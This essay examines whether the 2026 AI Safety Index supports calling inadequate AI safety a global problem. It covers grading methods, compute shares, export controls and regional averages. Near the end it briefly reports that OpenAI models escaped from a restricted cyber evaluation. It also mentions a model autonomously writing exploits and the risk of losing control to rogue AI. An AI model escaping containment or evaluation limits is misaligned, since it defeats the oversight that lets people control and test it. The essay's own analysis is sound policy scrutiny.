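# Is Inadequate AI Safety a Shared International Problem?

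## What the claim says and three ways to read it

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July, states that "Inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one." The index graded nine AI companies and failed three of them, xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. The institute is a non-profit founded in 2014, and its *Our mission* page gives its purpose as steering powerful technology away from extreme large-scale risks. It is also an advocate. It holds that companies are developing advanced AI unsafely and without accountability, and Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that it has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

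The Future of Life Institute supports its sentence only with the fact that the three failing grades are spread over three regions. This shows where weak safety practice turned up, but not whether a lapse in one country hurts people in another or whether governments have to act together to fix the problem. In ordinary speech, "global problem" can mean either of those. The Institute does believe that governments and companies must act together, and it writes in its mission statement that the issues it works on will need coordinated action "even amongst rivals", but a list of grades can't establish that need.

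### The basic terms

The companies in the Index build general-purpose AI models, programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can write text, produce software, answer scientific questions or operate a computer. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time, so both the models it covers and their risks keep changing. In the first half of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos, a system from the American company Anthropic, found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

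A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models or is investing to do so. Including investment matters because under a stricter definition a region might have no frontier developer, and then nobody could find weak practice there. When the Future of Life Institute chose its companies in the spring of 2026, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten for capability, but the Institute kept it on the list because of its sustained investment in research. The Institute also deliberately included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

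A safety gap is a safety practice that people expect of a developer but that is missing, weak or undisclosed. Many of the gaps in the Index concern safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. A framework might commit a company to test whether a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon and, if it does, to delay release until stronger safeguards are ready. DeepSeek has published no framework, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that Mistral publish a full one. xAI's framework includes thresholds, but the Institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model, so this practice counts as weak.

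External evaluation is the testing of a model by people outside the company that built it. They may be given access to the model before release to try to make it misbehave, or they may check the quality of tests the company ran itself. Evaluators can be more or less independent, since they may depend on the company for money or business. The Future of Life Institute asked companies about such ties in its 2026 survey.

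An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has released its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its output. The developer can't recall the model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on the developer's servers. Mistral, which releases models this way, told Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts such as its own, because the businesses that use its models decide how to adapt them and can build in whatever safety controls they need. Mistral is in effect disputing who should do part of the safety work, which makes its safety gaps harder to judge than those of a company that runs its models itself.

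An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The official names vary and change; the British one is the AI Security Institute. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026) reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that participants in a discussion of that summer's summits generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluation beyond the AI safety institutes.

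### Three claims in one phrase

With these terms it's possible to say more exactly what someone might mean by calling inadequate safety a global problem.

The most modest reading is that weak safety practice is found in every region that has frontier developers. This is the reading that the three failing grades directly support.

The claim might also mean that safety failures spill over, as when a model that a company developed or operates in one country harms people in another. The usual term for this is cross-border harm. This reading could be true even if only one developer in the world were careless.

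The most demanding reading is that countries must coordinate because none can reduce the risk enough by acting alone. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio comes close to this position in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025). He expects transformative AI to bring three kinds of catastrophic risk: destructive chaos from weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI systems. He argues that societies will flourish only if they recognise these risks as global and manage the technology as a global public good.

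One of these claims can be true of a problem when the others are false. Bad dentistry is prevalent in every country, but the harm doesn't spill over borders, and each country can improve its own dentists through licensing and training without a treaty. Few countries have nuclear reactors, but an accident at one can send fallout over neighbours that have none. Even this spillover doesn't mean that countries must coordinate, because only the country that owns the reactor can make it safe, and it needs nobody else's agreement to do so.

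Coordination can also be necessary when harm does not cross borders. Suppose dentists can easily move their practices abroad, and a country that requires expensive sterilisation loses them to its neighbour. Both governments may want clean clinics, but each may wait for the other to act first because it fears losing dentists, even though poor dental work harms only the patient.

The reactor example suggests a more precise version of the coordination claim. A country with no frontier developers can't make foreign developers careful by itself, so the claim is close to trivial for most of the world. It is more interesting when applied to the countries that do have them, above all the United States and China. If either could reduce the risk enough through its own laws, the claim would be false, however exposed other countries might be.

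### What would count for and against each claim

The prevalence claim is the easiest to test. It would be supported if different assessors, each applying one standard to all developers, found similar safety gaps in every region. A region whose developers consistently had sound frameworks and did well in external evaluations would count against it. "Not a regional one" could also mean something stronger, that a developer's home region makes no difference to how safe its practices are. One failing company per region can't show that, and the four highest-ranked companies in the Index are all American or American-owned. Testing this stronger version would require several companies from each region, and the Index includes only one from Europe.

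Companies control most of what outsiders know about them, which complicates any such comparison. The Future of Life Institute concedes that this makes poor transparency hard to tell apart from poor practice. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing looks much like one that doesn't test. This problem may also affect some regions more than others. The Institute gave its reviewers background on Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by assumptions from the United States and Europe, where voluntary self-governance and public documentation play a larger part.

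Company transparency is a second useful measure, but only with figures for each company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, includes an average transparency score for AI companies, which fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The drop could reflect a decline in every region, a collapse among one country's companies, or a change in which companies the scorers assessed, and we can't tell which from the average alone.

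The best evidence for the spillover claim would be documented cases in which an injury or loss in one country can be traced to a model from another. It should also be plausible that the model made a difference, because criminals attacked foreign computers long before they had AI. The claim would look weaker if the serious harms stayed mostly in the countries where companies built and ran the models, or if the foreign victims would have suffered the same harm anyway.

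Some cross-border harms put a government under much more pressure than others to seek help from other governments. When an American chatbot gives dangerous advice to a user in France, the harm crosses a border in the sense of the definition, but France can regulate the chatbot as it regulates imported food or toys. But when a French hospital loses its records to an attacker abroad, the attacker may be using a model that was never on sale in France, so rules for the French market would do little to stop him.

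The speed of the harm also affects how governments respond and how easily evidence can be found. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI harm across borders, contrasts sudden shocks, such as a market collapse or an attack on critical infrastructure, with risks that build up gradually and diffusely. Sudden shocks can give governments strong reasons to coordinate because the consequences of doing nothing are immediately visible. With gradual risks, states and companies may rationally invest too little and rely on others to bear the risk. Gradual harm is also difficult to trace to a particular model or country, so a short list of documented cases would be weaker evidence against spillover than it first appears.

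The coordination claim is the hardest to test, partly because whether a country has reduced a risk "enough" depends on how much risk its people will accept, which can't be settled by measurement. Some evidence would still bear on it. The claim gains support if dangerous models can come from several countries, so that strict rules in one don't bind developers in the others, or if developers and governments that take precautions fall behind those that don't. It loses support if one country controls so much of what frontier developers need that it can set terms for the rest, or if domestic defences, such as fixing software flaws faster, reduce the danger whatever foreign developers do. It would also be good evidence against the claim if a country tightened its rules alone, lost little by it and other countries followed.

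Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, such calls apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. A company might set this condition because caution by a single company is useless, or because it would rather not stop. Its statements are therefore weaker evidence about whether acting alone works than what happens to those who do it.

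The answer may also differ by risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study that surveyed 272 experts by questionnaire, concludes that domestic regulation might deal with some risks, but that weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation and competitive dynamics extend beyond any single country. The experts treated competition as a serious risk in itself, and put the chance of catastrophic outcomes at 14 to 17% for competitive dynamics and governance failures if business goes on as usual. These figures are expert judgements and don't show that such outcomes will occur.

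In *What should be internationalised in AI governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) sort the issues more systematically. They start from the premise that international cooperation takes considerable resources and that many AI issues can do without it. They examine nine policy areas for four reasons states might have to cooperate: harm that crosses borders; regulatory arbitrage, where companies move to escape strict rules, as the dentists did; uneven capacity to govern, since some states lack the staff and expertise to oversee AI; and interoperability, the need for national rules to fit together. Not all of these reasons make cooperation necessary. Matching paperwork, for example, would save companies and regulators trouble, but a country could keep its people safe without it. A long list of benefits from cooperation therefore doesn't prove the coordination claim.

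*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the opposing case, that the United States should focus on governing frontier AI at home. It argues that the political climate is poor for ambitious global agreements and that countries will guard their sovereignty over a technology this fundamental. It accepts that diplomacy is prudent, but holds that a country with working domestic rules will be best placed to use any brief opening for international cooperation. Most of this concerns what governments can achieve, and someone could accept all of it and still believe that no country can reduce the risk enough alone. Refuting the coordination claim would require showing that domestic rules are sufficient, and the difficulty of getting a treaty is not evidence that they are.

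## Where frontier developers and their computing power are

The United States produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea five. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each. Stanford HAI takes these figures from a database compiled by hand at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI includes a model if it advanced the state of the art, is historically important or is often cited by other researchers. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", and the count is incomplete for both. A model counts towards a country's total if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice.

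China looks stronger in a count of developers. Of the twenty organisations that Stanford HAI charts as the most productive of 2025, eleven are Chinese (counting Hong Kong), eight are American and one, LG AI Research, is South Korean. OpenAI leads with 19 models, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. No European organisation is on the chart, but the lowest-ranked organisations have one model each, so the chart may omit others that also have one.

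Neither count ranks the models by ability. One common ranking comes from Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the best American model, from Anthropic, led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives their scores as 1,503 and 1,464. The percentage means little because Arena's scale, like the chess rating scale, has no natural zero. Under the standard chess rating formula, the 39-point difference implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

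Public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes are also a poor guide to dangerous abilities. Models from the Chinese company Moonshot rank high on them, but Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, to have significantly weaker cyber capabilities than the newest American frontier models.

### How far open-weight models trail

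In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, meaning that an open-weight model reached a given level of performance about four months after a closed model did. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks. The lag can vary by task, so the institute's estimate may not hold for biology or persuasion.

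The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that China as a whole trails the United States by around 6.5 months, according to Heffernan. American developers have roughly sixteen times as much training compute, the computing power used to build a model, as Chinese developers. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the institute calculated that this advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that Chinese developers close roughly half of that gap through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. If that's right, part of China's position depends on access to American models, and better defences against distillation would lengthen the lag.

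Many models are both Chinese and open-weight, but Mistral releases open-weight models from France, and a Chinese company can keep a model on its own servers.

Even the longest of these estimates is short. If a closed model can find serious flaws in widely used software, its developer can restrict access while others fix them. But if the lag holds, anyone with enough hardware could run a comparable model about half a year later.

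### Counting computing power

Frontier models need very large numbers of specialised chips, and researchers can estimate where these are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the share of computing power that has ended up in each country since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers who owned the chips at the end of 2025. A separate Epoch AI dataset records where large chip clusters were located in May 2025.

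| What the figure counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Computing power owned, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% |
| Performance of clusters by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

The American share is at least five times the Chinese share in every row, but China's share varies threefold across rows. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on an Nvidia chip) reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the ownership figure would bring China to between 8 and 9% of the world total. The location figure covers only known clusters, and Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same source, treat the Chinese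 numbers as lower bounds.

China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter relaying Epoch AI's figures, puts China at 18% of the world's AI chips by number but under 10% by computing power, since many of its chips are weaker. The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a forecasting project, puts China's share at around 11% by the electricity the chips draw. The newsletter also puts the American share of new computing power at 78% in the first half of 2026, so the gap has been widening.

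ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count all of China's computing power, including capacity rented abroad and smuggled chips. Two of its writers made independent estimates, one by adding up the supply of chips and the other by working back from what Chinese models need, and both arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Their agreement is encouraging, but they are confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude.

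Most frontier developers also don't own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025. A country with a large share of the world's chips therefore doesn't necessarily have an equally large share of frontier research.

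### The case of Google DeepMind

A map of where researchers work would look quite different from Stanford HAI's count of notable models by country. Google DeepMind's main laboratory is in London, but its owner is American, and Stanford HAI credits its research to Google when it counts models by organisation. In the count by country, the United Kingdom has one notable model for 2025, so at most one of Google's twelve models can have counted as British.

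DeepMind's chips belong to its parent company, Google, which holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's capacity. That would make DeepMind one of the two developers with the most computing power in 2025, along with OpenAI, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* supports the same conclusion. The data centres need not be in Britain, and people use the finished models all over the world.

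*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates what a country's companies do anywhere from what anyone does on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one such activity takes place on Swiss soil. Liu and Turobov argue that neither connection alone gives a government control. In DeepMind's case, Britain can legislate for research in London and for models sold to British users, but it can't direct the owner's budget or most of the owner's chips. The United States has authority over the owner. I'd therefore be wary of counting DeepMind under only one of these countries when deciding who has to act.

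### Countries outside the three regions

South Korea comes closest to being a fourth frontier region, largely through LG AI Research, which produced four notable models in 2025. Canada produced one. Japan doesn't appear in Stanford HAI's chart of selected countries, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists it with Britain and Germany as traditional supercomputing powers that now play a marginal role in AI.

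The Gulf states and India are better known for planned data centres than for models. Epoch AI lists a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and run with American partners, and a one-gigawatt campus that Reliance Industries plans in the Indian state of Gujarat. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, more than the 21 it projects for Europe by 2031. Some of these projects may never reach full size. Those that do will not necessarily create local frontier developers, because customers anywhere can rent the machines. The intended users of the Abu Dhabi campus include American companies.

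Africa, South America and Oceania have no frontier developer. No organisation from these regions is in Stanford HAI's top twenty, and none of their countries appears in its chart of notable models for 2025. Brazil's announced data centres would make it a host for computing power, not a frontier developer.

### How American export controls shape the map

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly every leading AI chip, but American companies design most of them, and the United States claims authority over their sale abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who needs a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, traces the current controls to October 2022 and says they are meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI.

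US export policy has since tightened and then loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for certain chips exported to China, so that officials would review licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Its conditions capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that went to American users.

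Few chips seem to have moved as a result. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports from congressional disclosures that American companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868. The disclosures list the approved orders as not shipped, and Nvidia says it has stopped sending the chips. Nvidia also filed five applications to send over 1.1 million chips to ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. A Russian technology site reported in *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026) that officials returned all five without action.

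Those applications point to a weakness in controls on shipping. A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one in a third country. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect three days later.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. By the same test, Google DeepMind is American. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of peak chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips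 Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, more than 2,000 times the limit.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. A foreign data centre that starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit needs permission for the new use, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the requirement.

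According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exports of the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, as exports to about 40 other countries already did. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the deliveries. Officials cite the risk that the chips will end up elsewhere, and there is some evidence of this in Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

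It's too early to know how much the November rule will change. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't ban American chips in allied countries. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights. The remaining rules govern who gets computing power, and neither Chinese nor American developers get more or less of it based on how carefully they test their models.

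### Why concentration might make the problem easier

Poleg adds up the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models year by year and shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. This offers some hope that their two governments could set the safety rules for the whole frontier, if the most dangerous abilities appear first in frontier models and nearly all the companies that can train such models answer to one of those governments. Other governments wouldn't have to pass rules of their own, even though their people share the risk.

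I think the argument is right about the first appearance of a dangerous ability but weaker about what follows. Open-weight models don't undermine it by themselves, because most of the leading ones come from the United States and China, whose governments could regulate their release. Once a model is released, though, those governments can no longer control it, and any government may have to deal with its misuse. Developers also learn to build capable models with fewer resources. Stanford HAI describes an American model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. As costs fall, companies in Seoul, Paris or Abu Dhabi may be able to build what only the leaders can build today, and more governments will have to act unless Washington and Beijing can hold everyone else back.

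A bolder version of the argument is that the United States could act alone, because it has most of the computing power and controls the sale of the best chips. Its position may get stronger. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. But after four years of export controls, Chinese developers are months behind and still competing. Withholding chips can slow a foreign developer, but it can't make that developer run safety tests, and a developer that has been slowed may feel it has even less time for them.

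Two countries is still a small number for an international problem, and other governments could help or obstruct. Taiwan has the foundry that both countries' developers have relied on, South Korea has two of the three leading makers of the memory AI chips need, and Britain has DeepMind's researchers.

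## How the AI Safety Index grades companies, and whether its finding holds

The claim that inadequate safety is global depends on three failing grades and on which companies the Future of Life Institute chose to grade. xAI, which received one of the failing grades, missed passing by a few hundredths of a point.

### From evidence to a grade

The Institute starts from 37 indicators. Each is a topic on which its staff gather facts about every company, such as whether outside experts could test a model before release. The Institute kept 35 of them from the previous edition and added two, on serious incidents and on military use. The indicators fall into six domains:

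- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): the tests a company ran on its current flagship model.
- Current Harms (9): scores on public safety benchmarks, safeguards, privacy, incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of the company's published rules.
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4): company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
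- Information Sharing (10): published documents, voluntary pledges, incident reporting and lobbying.

The Index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, most of it public, including research papers, news reports, benchmark results and the system cards in which developers describe a new model's abilities and tests. On 20 April, the Institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and this was xAI's first refusal since the first edition.

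Staff then put their findings into sheets with a column for each company. In the row on biological and chemical weapons, the entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 lists five kinds of test, including one in which eleven biology and chemistry experts probed the model for help with known weapons. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral contain only "Not Mentioned", but the reviewers still have to grade those companies.

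Seven unpaid reviewers graded the companies. Stuart Russell and Sharon Li teach at American universities, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj at Canadian ones, Robert Trager at Oxford and Yi Zeng in Beijing. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company one letter grade in each. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. The four indicators on Existential Safety therefore together count as much as the ten on Information Sharing.

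The letter grades follow the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus or minus changes the value by about 0.3.

| Company | Home | Score | Grade | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Existential Safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
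| Google DeepMind | London, US owner | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | F | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | D- | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | No |

### How close the failing grades were

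The Institute's abbreviated scale omits the score at which a D- begins, but the published grades imply it. They fit the rule that a company gets the highest letter grade whose value its score reaches. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, earns a C+ because a B- requires 2.7. A D- is worth 0.7 on the standard scale, so xAI appears to have failed by about 0.05, though the Institute doesn't give this figure.

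Raising xAI's grade in one domain by 0.3, the usual step from a D to a D+, would have closed the 0.05 gap, because the overall score is an average of six domains. If only three reviewers graded a domain, one of them could have lifted xAI over the threshold by raising its grade there by a full letter.

Completing the survey might have been enough on its own to keep xAI, the US company, out of the group described as "one each from the US, China, and Europe". Survey completion is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing, alongside others such as whether a company reports serious incidents to governments. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, which they don't have to do, full marks for a completed survey would have added about 0.07 to xAI's overall score.

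The number of failures also depends on the rule for converting scores to letters. If the Institute rounded each score to the nearest letter, xAI and DeepSeek would both get a D- and only Mistral would fail. The Institute's web page for the Index describes a coarser scale with no pluses or minuses, on which a D is worth 1.0. If a company had to reach 1.0 to pass, five would fail, including all three Chinese companies. None of these rules is obviously wrong, but only the one the Institute used produces one failure per region.

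The mismatch between the two scales is one of several errors in the Institute's documents. The full report gives OpenAI a C in its tables and a C+ in its text. The C matches the cut-offs, since OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ requires 2.3. The report also states that no company exceeds a C- for Existential Safety, though the best grade in its table is a D+. It says there are eight companies but names nine. These errors don't change any company's score, but they suggest that nobody checked the letter grades very closely, and the regional finding is about those grades.

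### What the regional averages look like

The selection rule is also a problem because the Institute reserves a place for each region, so the list would include its one European company, Mistral, whatever its rank in capability. Saying that one company failed in each region also hides the difference in failure rates, since that is one of five American companies (20%), one of three Chinese companies (33%) and the only European company (100%).

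Averages use more information than a count of failures does. The five American companies average 1.78, the three Chinese companies average 0.74, and Mistral, the only European company, scores 0.33. The American average is more than twice the Chinese one, so region seems to matter a good deal.

But the American companies' scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread of about two points, while the American and Chinese averages are one point apart. Knowing that a company is American is therefore a poor guide to its grade. xAI, for example, scored below two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. With so few companies, the American lead could also be partly due to chance. If these eight scores were assigned at random to five American and three Chinese companies, the American companies would do at least this well about one time in nineteen.

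Europe's average depends on whether Google DeepMind, the third-best company in the Index, counts as European. Its laboratory is in London, but its owner is American. Counting it as European raises Europe's average from 0.33 to 1.17, above China's, and lowers the American average slightly, to 1.73. The worst company in the Index would still be European.

The Institute hasn't been consistent about where DeepMind belongs. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), the press release for an earlier edition, placed the non-Chinese companies in "the United States and United Kingdom". In 2026 the Institute called Mistral "the top European AI company" and made its last place a key finding, under the heading "European dissonance". That finding is about one company, and it doesn't hold if DeepMind is classified by where it is based rather than by who owns it.

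A breakdown by domain is more informative. The Institute publishes only letter grades for the domains, so the averages below are rough estimates that use the minimum value for each letter.

| Domain | Five US companies | Three Chinese companies | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 0 |
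| Information Sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Existential Safety | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0 |

American companies lead Chinese ones by a wide margin in four domains and visibly in Existential Safety, where no company does well. The lead almost disappears in Current Harms, the domain that depends most on how models behave and what has gone wrong with them, and least on what companies write about themselves. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both did better there than Meta or xAI. Reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results and marked xAI down over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

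This does not prove that American and Chinese models are equally safe. Much of the record of harm consists of lawsuits and press investigations, which may be easier to find for American companies. Reviewers mentioned wrongful-death suits involving OpenAI's and Google's products, but a short record for a Chinese company could mean either less harm or less reporting. The domain also combines very different things, such as military contracts and benchmark scores. Still, most of the regional gap comes from the domains where companies earn their grades by documenting what they do.

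The Index still counts against the idea that weak safety is confined to one region. No company scored above a C+ overall or above a D+ for Existential Safety, and the best company from each region fell short of what the reviewers consider adequate. These results support the Institute's claim better than the three failures do, because they don't depend on Mistral or on which grade counts as failing.

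### Who failed in earlier editions

The set of failing companies has changed with each of the last three editions. In summer 2025 the Institute graded seven companies, and Hardin reports that two failed, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), both of them Chinese. A headline writer at the time could have called failing on safety a Chinese problem.

In the winter 2025 edition, less than five months later, no company failed. The lowest grade, as listed in the 2026 report, was Alibaba Cloud's D-. xAI and DeepSeek then fell from a D to an F in the 2026 report, and Mistral, which the Institute had never graded before, also received an F.

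These shifts could reflect worse safety practice, but other things changed too. Both new indicators went into Current Harms, where xAI received an F. Trager joined the panel, and xAI stopped answering the survey. The Institute says it keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow a company over time. Such comparisons are reasonable for large changes, but a change of a few tenths of a point is harder to interpret.

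The group at the top has been steadier. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Institute's release for the winter edition, described a growing divide between the top three, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and five "stragglers", of which two were American (Meta and xAI) and three Chinese. Meta has since pulled ahead of the other stragglers but is still closer to Z.ai than to DeepMind. The Index has thus mostly separated three companies from the rest. All three have American owners, but the American companies Meta and xAI have not joined them.

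The first edition came out in late 2024 and covered only six companies. There is no later edition to check the 2026 result against. On 2 December 2026, the Institute's home page still listed the summer edition among its recent projects. The previous winter's edition came out on 2 December 2025, so the next may come soon. If xAI answers the survey and passes, the finding will need different support.

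### Does the Index penalise open models?

Mistral has objected most directly. It argued that the Institute had designed its criteria for closed models, according to *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, a report by the news agency AFP carried by Boursorama. The company again pointed out that its customers can add their own safety controls, and said it complies with the European Union's AI Act.

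The objection is partly valid for some indicators. One measures whether a company prevents fine-tuning, which is further training by a user, from disabling a model's safeguards. A company can refuse or monitor such training if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not once it has released the weights. Watermarks, the hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-made, are also hard to enforce on a model that users can modify.

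Both of those indicators are in Current Harms, though, and they can't explain Mistral's overall grade. Even if the reviewers had given Mistral the same C- for Current Harms as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, its overall score would still have been below 0.7. Most of what Mistral lacks has little to do with how it distributes its models. A developer of open-weight models can publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders test a model before release. Arguably, it should do more before release than a developer of closed models, because it can't withdraw the model afterwards.

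The Chinese companies' results also weaken Mistral's argument. Boursorama notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish many open-weight models too, and all three ranked above Mistral. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told AFP that he had expected more from a European company. He also said in The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* that the Institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey. By answering, Mistral could have explained how it divides safety work with its customers.

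Mistral seems to disagree with more than the choice of indicators. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called the American debate over AI safety a cover for rivals' "negligence" and said that his company won't slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). A company with this view has little reason to seek a better grade from a safety institute.

The open-weight objection also complicates the regional comparison, because all four companies from outside the United States publish open-weight models, while the three leaders are known for closed ones. With only nine companies, nobody can separate the effect of a developer's region from that of how it releases its models. Grading several European companies that keep their models closed, or several American ones that publish their weights, would help.

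### Is it a test of safety or of disclosure?

A more general complaint is that the reviewers graded the companies' paperwork. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns its business readers that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use, and that a strong score for governance or disclosure doesn't show how well a model will resist an attack. It notes elsewhere that models from OpenAI, which has the second-best score in the Index, escaped from a restricted cyber evaluation.

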